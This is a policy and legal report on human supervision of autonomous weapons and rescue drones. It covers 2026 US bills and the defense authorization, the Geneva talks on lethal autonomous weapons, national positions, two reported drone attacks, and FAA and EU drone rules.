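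Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill, would have the Pentagon identify who is responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" each use of force. For five years, a commander or operator would also have to check every target against a source that AI alone did not produce. The bill covers "artificial intelligence-enabled" systems as well as autonomous weapons, so it would probably apply to targeting software that may fall outside the directive. Beyer also asked the Pentagon to report how often the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force, which would give later lawmakers some evidence of the drawbacks of supervision.

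Gillibrand's bill goes furthest. It would prohibit autonomous weapons apart from a short list of exceptions. For any other autonomous weapon, the Pentagon would need a joint resolution of Congress naming the weapon and its mission, and the permission would lapse after three years. Congress would have to decide publicly on every new type of weapon, which three officials now do in private, and it may be a poor judge of drone software.

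All five sponsors allowed for weapons that shoot down missiles, but under different conditions. The table applies the bills to two examples from the discussion of the directive: a munition that circles for an hour and chooses which tank to attack, and the Phalanx gun on a crewed ship with a sailor watching it.

| Sponsor | Circling munition | Phalanx on a crewed ship |
|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Needs review and constant monitoring, unless the secretary finds it safer unwatched and no committee objects | Exempt from the monitoring and review rules |
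| Kelly | Needs certification by the testing director; supervision only where the design makes it "appropriate" | Allowed while human supervision is part of the design |
| Schiff | Needs senior review; may not pick new targets after losing its link, if it counts as an unmanned platform | Exempt if there is no time to approve each shot and no death or serious injury is foreseeable |
| Gillibrand | Prohibited unless Congress approves it by name | Allowed if the secretary certifies that the sailor can intervene and stop it |
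| Beyer | Needs a second source for each target, which is hard when the munition finds the target after launch | Exempt |

The exceptions could have large effects. The directive exempts a defensive gun only from the senior review, but Coons and Reed would exempt it from their bill's policy and main requirements. Gillibrand left out the directive's exemption for defending unmanned vessels, so the same gun on a drone ship would generally need an act of Congress. Schiff's exception for urgent defense lists "unmanned aircraft systems" as a separate category. He presumably meant to exempt defenses against drones, but the wording could also cover drones themselves.

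### The Senate committee's version

The Senate Armed Services Committee, which has a Republican majority, finished its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defense bill on June 10, two days after Coons and Reed introduced their bill. The draft largely follows the Coons-Reed text and includes substantial parts of Kelly's, according to the Arms Control Association. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Kelly's addition was meant to keep people in authority over lethal force. The defense bill reached the full Senate on June 15 as S. 4784 (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026).

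The committee was not trying to slow the technology down. Its draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. But as the Arms Control Association describes it, an autonomous weapon would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise it;
- give them a way to intervene or terminate its operation;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- supply its controllers with adequate monitoring data;
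- keep records of its target selection data and logic;
- operate within the law of armed conflict, treaties, the rules of engagement and department policy.

This is the most concrete meaning anyone in Congress has given to "appropriate levels of human judgment". The record-keeping requirement may prove the most useful. An operator may not be able to veto a shot in time, but investigators can later use a log of what the software detected to work out why the system fired and whether the operator had a real chance to stop it.

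The committee would also set up a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Kelly's bill, which describes the idea in more detail, models it on aviation safety reporting and includes cases in which a system picked the wrong target and nobody fired. Today, if a drone marks an ambulance as an enemy truck and the operator cancels the attack, the rest of the military might never hear about it. With a repository, engineers could find out that the same software had made the same mistake in three other units.

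The Pentagon's director of operational testing would be responsible for much of the testing, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Unless Congress restored the money, the office would have to do the extra work with far fewer people.

The draft would bar the Pentagon from using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft's ban does not cover the choice of targets, so an AI system could recommend which missile silos to strike, as long as a person decided whether to launch. Gillibrand's bill would have prohibited the use of AI for both targeting and launch decisions.

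The draft would write the directive's senior review into law, but Basumallik and colleagues note that it does not directly address the waiver. A directive cannot excuse anyone from a statute, so if the law made no exception for urgent need, the deputy secretary might lose the power to skip the review in a war. The commentary suggests keeping some power to waive the rules and, if Congress chooses detailed ones, letting them expire after one or two years. That would force Congress to revisit rules that age quickly, but the rules would lapse if members could not agree on a replacement.

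The House was willing to let the Pentagon write the rule as long as it covered certain subjects, while the Senate committee wanted to write much of the rule itself. Section 1513 of a subcommittee text from the House Armed Services Committee calls for an update of the policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The House markup that Basumallik and colleagues examined would give the Pentagon a year to finish the update and require it to preserve "existing human command responsibility". In nearly the same words as Beyer's bill, the markup would also require procedures to identify the people who authorize, supervise and terminate the use of force.

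### The December compromise

By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill, but the Senate's version was still the committee's draft (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). That month, the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to put robust safeguards in the final bill in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

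The House Armed Services Committee released the 4,110-page negotiated text of the FY2027 defense authorization bill on December 8. It was not yet law. The House Rules Committee planned to meet on it the next day, and the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a measure to fund the government past that Friday, according to Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year since 1961, so some version will probably pass.

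It is unconfirmed whether the Senate committee's supervision rules survived the negotiations. In the text from the House of Representatives, no section in the procurement or research titles has a heading about supervising autonomous weapons. The nearest is section 113, on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" to protect against small drones. This is only weak evidence that the negotiators dropped the rules, because the House committee had put its provision in Title XV, and Coons and Reed had drafted theirs as a change to acquisition law, which usually has a separate title. Until the president signs a new act, the 2024, 2025 and 2026 provisions still require the Pentagon to brief, report and notify.

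## What international law and other states require

US forces, like those of every other country, must follow the law of war whatever happens to the December bill. The main treaties in that law do not mention autonomous weapons, but its rules on attacks apply to any weapon.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military targets, such as soldiers, tanks and ammunition stores. It forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm a commander expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attack planners to do everything feasible to check that the target is military and to limit civilian harm.

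All three rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that more than 170 states have joined, including Russia, Ukraine, China and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined, but the rules are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

These rules bind states and people because only states and people can follow them or be held responsible for breaking them. Somebody has to decide what harm to expect from an attack and whether it is excessive. A soldier who deliberately attacks civilians commits a war crime. A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if nobody can show which soldier was at fault.

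### Whether anyone has to watch

Article 57 of the protocol is the closest thing to a supervision rule in existing law. It requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. An operator watching a drone's video who sees children climb out of the targeted truck must therefore call off the strike if there is still time. But the article does not require the drone to send video. Artillery is not considered illegal even though its crews can't recall a shell after firing it.

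A shell lands within a minute or two, though, while the munition in the earlier example circles for an hour. Suppose civilian cars enter its area at random, about two an hour on average. The chance that at least one arrives is around 3 percent during a one-minute flight and about 86 percent over an hour. A commander's check of the area before launch will therefore probably still be accurate when a shell lands, but not after the munition has circled for an hour. The commander can compensate by choosing a smaller area, a shorter flight or a target that no civilian vehicle resembles, or by having somebody watch. Supervision may sometimes be the only way to comply with the law, even though the law does not require it for its own sake.

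The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a Geneva organization that promotes the law of war. Its delegate told a diplomatic meeting that the law does not necessarily demand direct human control over a weapon, but does require people to control its effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack". The remark is in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine-made transcript.

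At the same meeting, Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate gave the example of air defense, where operators have as little time as they do with the Phalanx gun. Israel said people could exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously. Panama wanted to keep human control in the text partly because a court needs to know whom to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in a war crime.

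None of these arguments shows that existing law contains a general duty to watch a weapon after launch. Singapore's example is persuasive for air defense but much less so for a drone that searches for an hour, because the operator may have several minutes to look at what the drone has found.

### Legal reviews under Article 36

Under Article 36 of the same protocol, a state that is studying, developing, buying or adopting a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances".

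Military lawyers reviewing a weapon look at how it works, how it performed in tests and how the armed forces plan to use it. They first check whether a treaty bans it outright, as one bans blinding lasers, and then whether soldiers can aim it at military targets and limit its effects. They can approve a weapon with conditions. For example, they might allow a drone that recognizes warships to be used on the open sea but not in a harbor full of fishing boats.

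A review covers a type of weapon, so it cannot determine whether a particular future attack will be proportionate. It requires human supervision only if the lawyers make that a condition. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results. Only a minority of states are known to have a formal procedure. The United States is not a party to the treaty that requires these reviews, but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

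Frequent software updates complicate these reviews, as they do the US senior review. A drone's performance also depends on where it flies, so an approval based on tests in summer fields is weak evidence that the same software will work in a snow-covered town.

### The talks in Geneva

States have been discussing rules specifically for autonomous weapons since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty has 128 parties and restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including one on blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision.

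In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. One was that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another was that human-machine interaction should ensure compliance with the law, though it could take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life. The principles also called for legal reviews and a responsible chain of human command. They are not binding, and a state could follow all of them without giving an operator a screen or a stop button.

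In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts. The group's Dutch chair wrote a draft and revised it after each round of talks. By December 2025, this draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for lethal autonomous weapons to comply with international law. ("GGE on LAWS" is the group's official abbreviation.)

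The rolling text was more specific than the 2019 principles about what states should do:

- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission limits without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- train operators, give them understandable displays and guard against automation bias.

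The text used "and/or" in its deactivation provision, so a munition with no radio link could comply if it had a self-destruct timer. This was a practical compromise, but the timer would not protect a civilian car that arrived before it ran out.

The draft also prohibited using such weapons if users could not anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It worded most of the practical measures with "should" rather than "must". At the 2026 meeting, Canada's delegate said the measures did not all apply in every case, while the ICRC argued that they were already a minimum and that states could not treat them as optional.

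### Word order and what it changed

Most campaigners want "meaningful human control" as the standard, but it never became the agreed wording. The British campaign group Article 36, named after the weapons review rule, popularized the phrase around 2013. Its supporters generally mean that an operator should understand the target and the surroundings, have time to act on that understanding, and be answerable for the result. As a treaty standard, it would exclude a nominal supervisor who approves 50 targets an hour without looking at them. A treaty that used the phrase would still need to define in detail what such control requires.

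The ICRC wrote in a submission to the UN secretary-general that the need for control should guide a treaty "even if 'human control' is not explicitly included" as a requirement. States that can't agree on the phrase could still agree to a time limit or a ban on certain targets.

In the final round of the experts' talks, delegates debated at length whether to write "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment". Israel wanted the second version because applying "human" to both words might suggest continuous human control of the weapon. The United Kingdom also preferred it, arguing that a military controls its weapons partly through technical limits and procedures. Greece and Canada liked the original but accepted the change. The new order seems to have been kept, since Türkiye used it when describing the text on the last evening.

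The group negotiating on autonomous weapons in Geneva officially adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The chair had proposed that they "stop the clock", and Reuters, in Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026), reported that they reached agreement on Saturday, September 5. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes that weakened the report. The final version left out the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, and all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covered only the law of war, while earlier drafts had covered international law as a whole, including human rights.

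The United States and Russia also forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report summarized in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The requirement would have been the strictest supervision rule in the text and, depending on its wording, might have put a person in the loop for every attack.

The report kept a fairly broad description of an autonomous weapon. Before the report was adopted, the chair said for the record that what matters is what a system "is capable of doing", whatever its designers intended. According to another unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair also distinguished, as US policy does, between a specific formation that people have selected and a category of target.

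The chair's reading and Directive 3000.09 differ on a robot with an unused autonomous mode. Under the chair's reading, the robot would count as autonomous because it has the capability. Under the directive, the answer depends on whether the weapon is meant to operate in that mode. The chair's reading is harder to evade, but it might also cover some missiles that soldiers have used for decades.

Türkiye joined the consensus with reservations. It did not accept that the report created new duties, and said the references to control did not require "constant direct human control" at every phase. It also understood the provision on legal reviews as applying only to the extent of each state's existing obligations. Türkiye has no duty under Article 36 because it is not a party to the 1977 protocol. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus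 Without Agreement?", seems a fair question, since governments adopted the text while recording different views of what it meant.

### What the Red Cross wants

The ICRC wants a treaty that goes beyond existing law. Since at least 2021, it has asked for limits on where forces use autonomous weapons, effective supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation (reprinted in a journal as ICRC, 2022). In a later paper, ICRC (2026), it proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people directly.

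Other autonomous weapons would be legal only with limits on their targets, duration, area and scale, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Humans would have to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time or, where necessary, the weapons would have to be able to destroy or disable themselves. These rules would probably still permit a ship's automatic gun on the open sea, but they would rule out most uses in a town.

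The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives three reasons for the ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously risk hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. If armies develop these weapons, police may acquire them too, and human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals could also get hold of them.

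The first reason is the most relevant to supervision. Software may learn to recognize a tank by its shape and heat, and a tank is a military target almost anywhere. But a soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands stops being a lawful target within a second or two, and a machine has to interpret that movement correctly through dust, from above, and perhaps at night. Better software could weaken this objection, but the concern about police and criminals would grow as the weapons improved.

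The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as warships, radars and tanks. Other objects become military targets only through their use, location or purpose. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning and ordinary passengers in the afternoon. A weapon programmed at noon to attack the bus could kill the passengers. Earlier drafts of the rolling text contained this restriction, but it had been removed by July 2026.

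### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, a meeting of all the parties in Geneva in the third week of November. Most of them wanted a treaty. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states would have accepted a deadline of one year.

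*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold writes for Lex International, which favors a treaty. Russia delayed the opening on Monday by blocking the agenda. By Thursday evening, the important words of the proposal were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. The wording then became weaker over about 36 hours, mostly in private negotiations.

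| When | What states would have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, adding rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding" parts |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
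| About 3:30 on Saturday | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Løvold's headline puts equal blame on the United States, but in his account of the final hours, only Russia rejected particular words. The United States had a more general objection. It preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, according to Jurist, a legal news service, while Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons.

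The final mandate gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The states will decide its legal status only after that.

Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" in a foreign ministry release, which Ziegler (2026) reprinted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Swiss have a point, because the group previously had only to formulate elements of an instrument and now has to write the instrument itself.

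The vague wording is probably less damaging than it looks. In 2019 the UN General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. Under the weapons convention itself, a 2002 mandate to negotiate "an instrument" on unexploded munitions led to a binding protocol within a year. But in both cases, the states most able to block a treaty were willing to have one. On autonomous weapons, Russia and the United States can each refuse a binding text in 2028 as easily as they could in 2026.

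Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could instead negotiate in a forum that doesn't require consensus, adopt a stricter text and let the objectors stay out. Governments did this with the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. In 2025 Lithuania left the one on cluster munitions, and five countries near Russia gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban. A treaty of this kind might stigmatize autonomous weapons over time, but it would not bind the armies most likely to build them in large numbers.

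### What other governments expect of an operator

Until there is a treaty, most of the specific rules on supervision are national. The main published positions are similar in tone but differ in what they would require a person to do.

| Who | Main idea | What the operator must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (2022) | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Supervise in real time, or rely on limits that people set beforehand |
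| Australia (2019) | A "system of control" from design to review after an attack | Follow the training, orders and rules of engagement for that weapon |
| NATO (2021) | "Governability", one of six principles for AI | Disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways |
| China (2022) | Prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones | Suspend an acceptable weapon at any time |

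The United Kingdom explicitly accepts either real-time supervision or limits set in advance. A British operator could therefore launch the circling munition and leave it unsupervised, provided that its limits suited the situation. This is close to the American position, though British ministers have said they want human involvement to be "meaningful".

Australia divides control of a weapon among many people. Engineers, testers, lawyers, trainers and commanders each restrict what the weapon can do, and the person who launches it is the last to do so. Armed forces already manage missiles in much this way. The weakness of this approach is that each person may assume someone else has dealt with a problem.

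NATO's principle comes closest to requiring a stop button, but it is a political commitment that does not bind member states, and it mentions deactivation only as an example of the steps that should be possible.

China's position may be the least restrictive, although it sounds the strictest. It lists five characteristics of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, act without any human control throughout the mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon apparently has to have all five, and few armies would want such a weapon. A drone that hunts tanks without supervision would fall outside the category because it attacks only tanks. If nobody could suspend the drone, it might not be "acceptable" either, and China has not explained what should happen to weapons that fit neither category.

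The United States and China moved closer to a common position on human control of AI in November 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China said in its account that AI should be kept "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

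Even if both sides confirmed Bessent's version, the word "involved" would not specify what the person has to do. A 2024 agreement is narrower but firmer. After Xi met President Biden in Lima that November, the White House said both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The drones near Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

Reports in 2026 described what was probably the first known case of drones killing soldiers without a person selecting the targets. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that about two years earlier, Ukraine sent a swarm of ten drones into a field near Bakhmut, where they killed at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said AI had identified the targets, and described the method as "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen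 area. His account is not ideal evidence, because a manufacturer has a commercial reason to make such a weapon sound effective.

A Russian drone killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. It flew with no link to the operators, failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

The rules that states and the ICRC have proposed would have treated the two attacks quite differently.

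| Rule | Swarm near Bakhmut | Drone at the gas station |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law of war | Legal if the crew had good reason to expect only enemy fighters there | Probably illegal, unless the fuel had a military use and the crew expected little civilian harm |
| Rolling text of December 2025 | Probably allowed, with limits on area, time and number of attacks | Barred if the tanks were civilian |
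| ICRC ban on targeting people | Barred, if the software looked for soldiers | Not barred, because it looked for fuel tanks |
| ICRC limit to objects military by nature | Would allow only targets such as military vehicles | Barred |
| ICRC limit to places without civilians | Allowed if the field was empty of civilians | Barred |
| Human review of each AI-selected target | Barred | Barred |
| China's "unacceptable" category | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

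Only a human review of each target would clearly have stopped both attacks, and states removed that requirement in September. The ICRC's better-known proposal, a ban on targeting people, would not have protected the three civilians. Its proposed limit on types of target would have, because a gas station can be a military target only through its use. Ukraine's swarm attack is harder for supporters of a ban to address. If the reports are right, the swarm killed enemy soldiers in a field, which a human pilot could have done legally, and a ban would have denied the weapon to the country under invasion.

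Jamming also makes such attacks hard to investigate. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once a drone has lost its link, investigators can establish who is to blame only from the instructions it received before launch. A commander who chose a category of target without seeing what the drone hit would be unlikely to be prosecuted, because international criminal law requires intent. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants states to accept enforceable duties when they use unpredictable weapons, and wants the companies that build them to be liable too.

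His argument is strongest when a drone misidentifies a protected object as the military target its operators intended. It is weaker for the Zaporizhzhia attack, because somebody chose propane tanks at a gas station as the target before the drone took off, and a court could judge that choice without knowing what the drone's sensors detected.

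## What operators of rescue drones, robots and vessels must do

The law on attacks does not apply to a drone searching for survivors, because it carries no weapon, and US weapons policy excludes unarmed platforms. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general law on supervising rescue machines. Fire chiefs must work with rules written mainly for other users, such as delivery companies, factories and cargo lines. Most of these rules protect bystanders, workers and other traffic from the machine, and few deal with how well it searches.

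Several of the rules are new, and three do not apply yet.

| Rule | What it covers | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Part 107 of the US aviation regulations | Civil drones under 55 pounds | In force since 2016 |
| Part 108 | Drone flight beyond visual line of sight | Proposed in August 2025, not yet final |
| EU Regulation 2019/947 | Civil drones, but usually not official rescue flights | In use since the end of 2020 |
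| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Design of ground robots and other machines | Applies from January 20, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI, including emergency dispatch software | Applies to dispatch software from December 2, 2027 |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) code for autonomous ships | Cargo ships | Voluntary since July 1, 2026 |
| NFPA 2400 | Drone programs of fire, police and other public safety agencies | Voluntary |

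### The pilot's duties under Part 107

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires every drone flight under Part 107 to have a remote pilot in command, who must hold an FAA certificate. This person is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. Someone without a certificate may work the controls only if the remote pilot in command supervises directly and can take over immediately.

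Under Part 107, the remote pilot doesn't have to steer the aircraft the whole time but must be able to direct it well enough to keep the flight within the rules. A firefighter can draw a search grid over a lake and let the drone fly it, as long as the firefighter can change its route or altitude or order it to land. In effect, Part 107 permits a human on the loop, but someone must still watch the search. The FAA accepts in its guidance that the radio link may fail and that the drone may then finish its program or fly home by itself. The pilot therefore has to plan the flight so that a drone out of control poses no undue hazard to people, property or other aircraft.

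The pilot must also be able to see the drone throughout the flight, with no aid except glasses or contact lenses. Binoculars and the drone's own camera do not count. The pilot does not have to watch the drone the whole time, though, because the FAA lets a second person do that. While the pilot looks down at a thermal image, a visual observer beside them can watch the drone, follow its height and direction, and look out for other aircraft. This suits a rescue crew well, since the pilot's attention is usually on the ground.

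CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes the requirement as uninterrupted visual contact by a pilot "or a network of visual observers". Without a waiver, a chain of observers cannot extend the drone's range, because the pilot must still be able to see it. CSIS considers the restriction appropriate for the low-risk flights that officials had in mind in 2016, but a serious limitation in disasters, when the affected area may stretch for dozens of miles. For example, if a crew can see a small drone 500 meters away, each stop covers about one kilometer of a river. Surveying a flood along 48 kilometers of river would take 48 stops, with a drive between stops.

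Part 107 also limits each person to one aircraft at a time, whether as pilot or observer. Three drones searching a hillside at once need three remote pilots, even if software flies all of them.

The FAA can waive the line-of-sight rule and the limit of one aircraft per person, but not the duties of the remote pilot in command. It may therefore let someone fly a drone they cannot see, or fly five at once, but Part 107 always requires a particular person who is responsible for the flight and able to direct it. The FAA seems to require line of sight mainly to prevent collisions, so it accepts substitutes for seeing the drone.

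Part 107 also has an exception for emergencies that arise during a flight. The pilot may break any of its rules as far as necessary to deal with the emergency, and must report to the FAA afterward if asked. For instance, if a helicopter suddenly appears, the pilot can climb above the usual 400-foot limit to avoid it. A burning house across town is not an in-flight emergency, so the exception does not let a fire department launch a drone toward it and fly it out of the pilot's sight.

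### How fire and police services get exceptions

US law lets a government body operate aircraft as "public aircraft" for certain governmental functions, including firefighting, search and rescue, and law enforcement. A fire department that wants to fly drones this way applies to the FAA for a certificate of waiver or authorization, which sets out where, how high and under what conditions it may fly. The department then decides for itself whether its pilots are competent and its drones airworthy. It must own the drone or lease it exclusively for at least 90 days, so a contractor's drone brought in on the day of a flood would probably not qualify.

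Many departments have pilots with Part 107 certificates and also hold an authorization for public aircraft, so they can fly under either set of rules. They have to choose one set before each flight and can't mix the two.

If a wildfire reaches the edge of an airport where a department has no permission to fly, the pilot can request emergency approval through the FAA's special governmental interest process. The pilot sends the details to an FAA operations center, which can approve the flight within hours and sometimes within minutes. The approval adds to an existing authorization or Part 107 certificate, so a department that has neither can't use the process. If the FAA refuses, the department must stay within the permissions it already has.

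In 2020 the FAA also began approving short flights beyond the pilot's sight for first responders when lives are at risk. The pilot generally has to keep the drone within 1,500 feet, low and close to buildings or trees, where crewed aircraft don't fly. This lets a crew look behind a burning warehouse without sending someone around the back to watch the drone.

A waiver for drones sent ahead of responders allows more. Police in Chula Vista, California, began such flights in 2018. When an emergency call comes in, a drone takes off from a rooftop and often reaches the address before the first patrol car, while a pilot at a police building watches its video. The department at first kept an observer on the roof to watch for other aircraft. As equipment improved, the FAA became willing to drop the observer if the drone stayed below a lower height limit and the department used receivers that pick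 up position signals from crewed aircraft, sometimes along with radar. A typical waiver now allows flights up to about 200 feet without an observer, and higher if the department can detect aircraft that send no signal. The FAA simplified the application in 2025, and departments began to get answers in days instead of months.

The low ceiling is a sensible precaution on an ordinary day, when there is little crewed traffic at 200 feet. In an emergency, however, air ambulances and police helicopters fly low and converge on the same place. The FAA can close the airspace around a disaster at the authorities' request, and the official in charge of the response then coordinates the aircraft taking part. But arranging a closure takes time, and a drone sent in response to a call may arrive within three minutes.

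All these exceptions keep a person in charge of each flight. What they relax is how that person knows where the drone is and what is near it. They also leave a department with a good deal of paperwork, and DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, called the system a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions". ("BVLOS" and "UAS" are the industry's abbreviations for beyond visual line of sight and unmanned aircraft systems.)

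### What Part 108 would put in place of the pilot

The FAA proposed Part 108 to make drone flights beyond the operator's sight routine, for public safety as well as for deliveries, farming and inspections. Part 107 would remain for simpler flights. AirData's *Part 108* explains that under the new rule, the FAA would approve an organization instead of an individual pilot. Drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, 24 times the limit in Part 107.

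The proposal would replace the remote pilot in command with two roles in each organization: an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the safety of all its flights, and one or more flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft in flight. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The drone would fly itself, and the coordinator could intervene with simple commands, such as hold position, change course or land, but could not steer it by hand. The proposal would also remove the limit of one aircraft per person. The number that a coordinator could oversee would depend on the design of the aircraft and the operator's approval.

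*Part 108 Explained*, by the training company Pilot Institute, describes this as autonomous flight "with minimal human supervision". That is accurate about how much a person would do during an ordinary flight, but less accurate about responsibility, which would pass from the pilot to the organization and its supervisor. If a drone hit a power line, investigators would have to ask why the organization had sent it on that route, how many other drones the coordinator was watching, and whether the maker's software had worked.

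The proposal also has to replace the people who watch for other aircraft. It relies on electronic detection of crewed aircraft, data services that keep drones away from one another, and a change to the right-of-way rules. Drones must currently give way to all other aircraft. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to yield to a Part 108 drone in some circumstances. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, and flights over the most densely populated areas.

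This could matter in rescues, because an air ambulance landing on a rural highway is not at a heliport or over a city. If its position transmitter had failed, its pilot might have to give way to a delivery drone that was barely visible. Most air ambulances do carry transmitters, so this should be rare. But the FAA was evidently uneasy about this part of the proposal, because in January 2026 it reopened public comments on the right-of-way rules and the broadcasting equipment. Ryan also mentions a later Government Accountability Office report that found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and unmanned aircraft.

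The proposed rule would also require drones to take off from "pre-designated, access-controlled locations" with FAA-approved boundaries, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. A launch box on a fire station roof would qualify, but if the final rule keeps this condition, a fire crew launching from a roadside beside a flooded river would still need to fly under Part 107 or a public aircraft authorization.

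The rule was not final when Ryan wrote on December 3, 2026. Congress had given the FAA 16 months from the proposal's publication to finish it, which made the deadline December 7. The White House office that reviews regulations received the final text on July 10 and still had it nearly five months later, although AirData notes that such reviews normally take up to 90 days. AirData expected the rule to be published in late 2026 or in 2027, take effect one or two months after that, and be fully implemented about a year later. Fire departments will therefore need their waivers for some time even if the FAA publishes the rule promptly.

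### Europe leaves rescue flights to each country

EU Regulation 2019/947 sorts civil drone flights by risk. In the lowest category, "open", a drone under 25 kilograms needs no permit if it stays below 120 meters and in sight of its pilot. Flights out of sight normally belong to the "specific" category, in which the operator assesses the risks and the national aviation authority approves the operation. The riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers, belong to the "certified" category, which has rules similar to those for ordinary aircraft. A European authority usually approves a whole plan, including the crew, the area and what the drone does if it loses its link, whereas the FAA waives individual rules.

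The regulation also defines an autonomous operation more narrowly than most people would, as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. A drone that flies a search grid by itself while a pilot stands ready to redirect it is only "automatic", and the open category allows it. Autonomous operations need approval in one of the higher categories.

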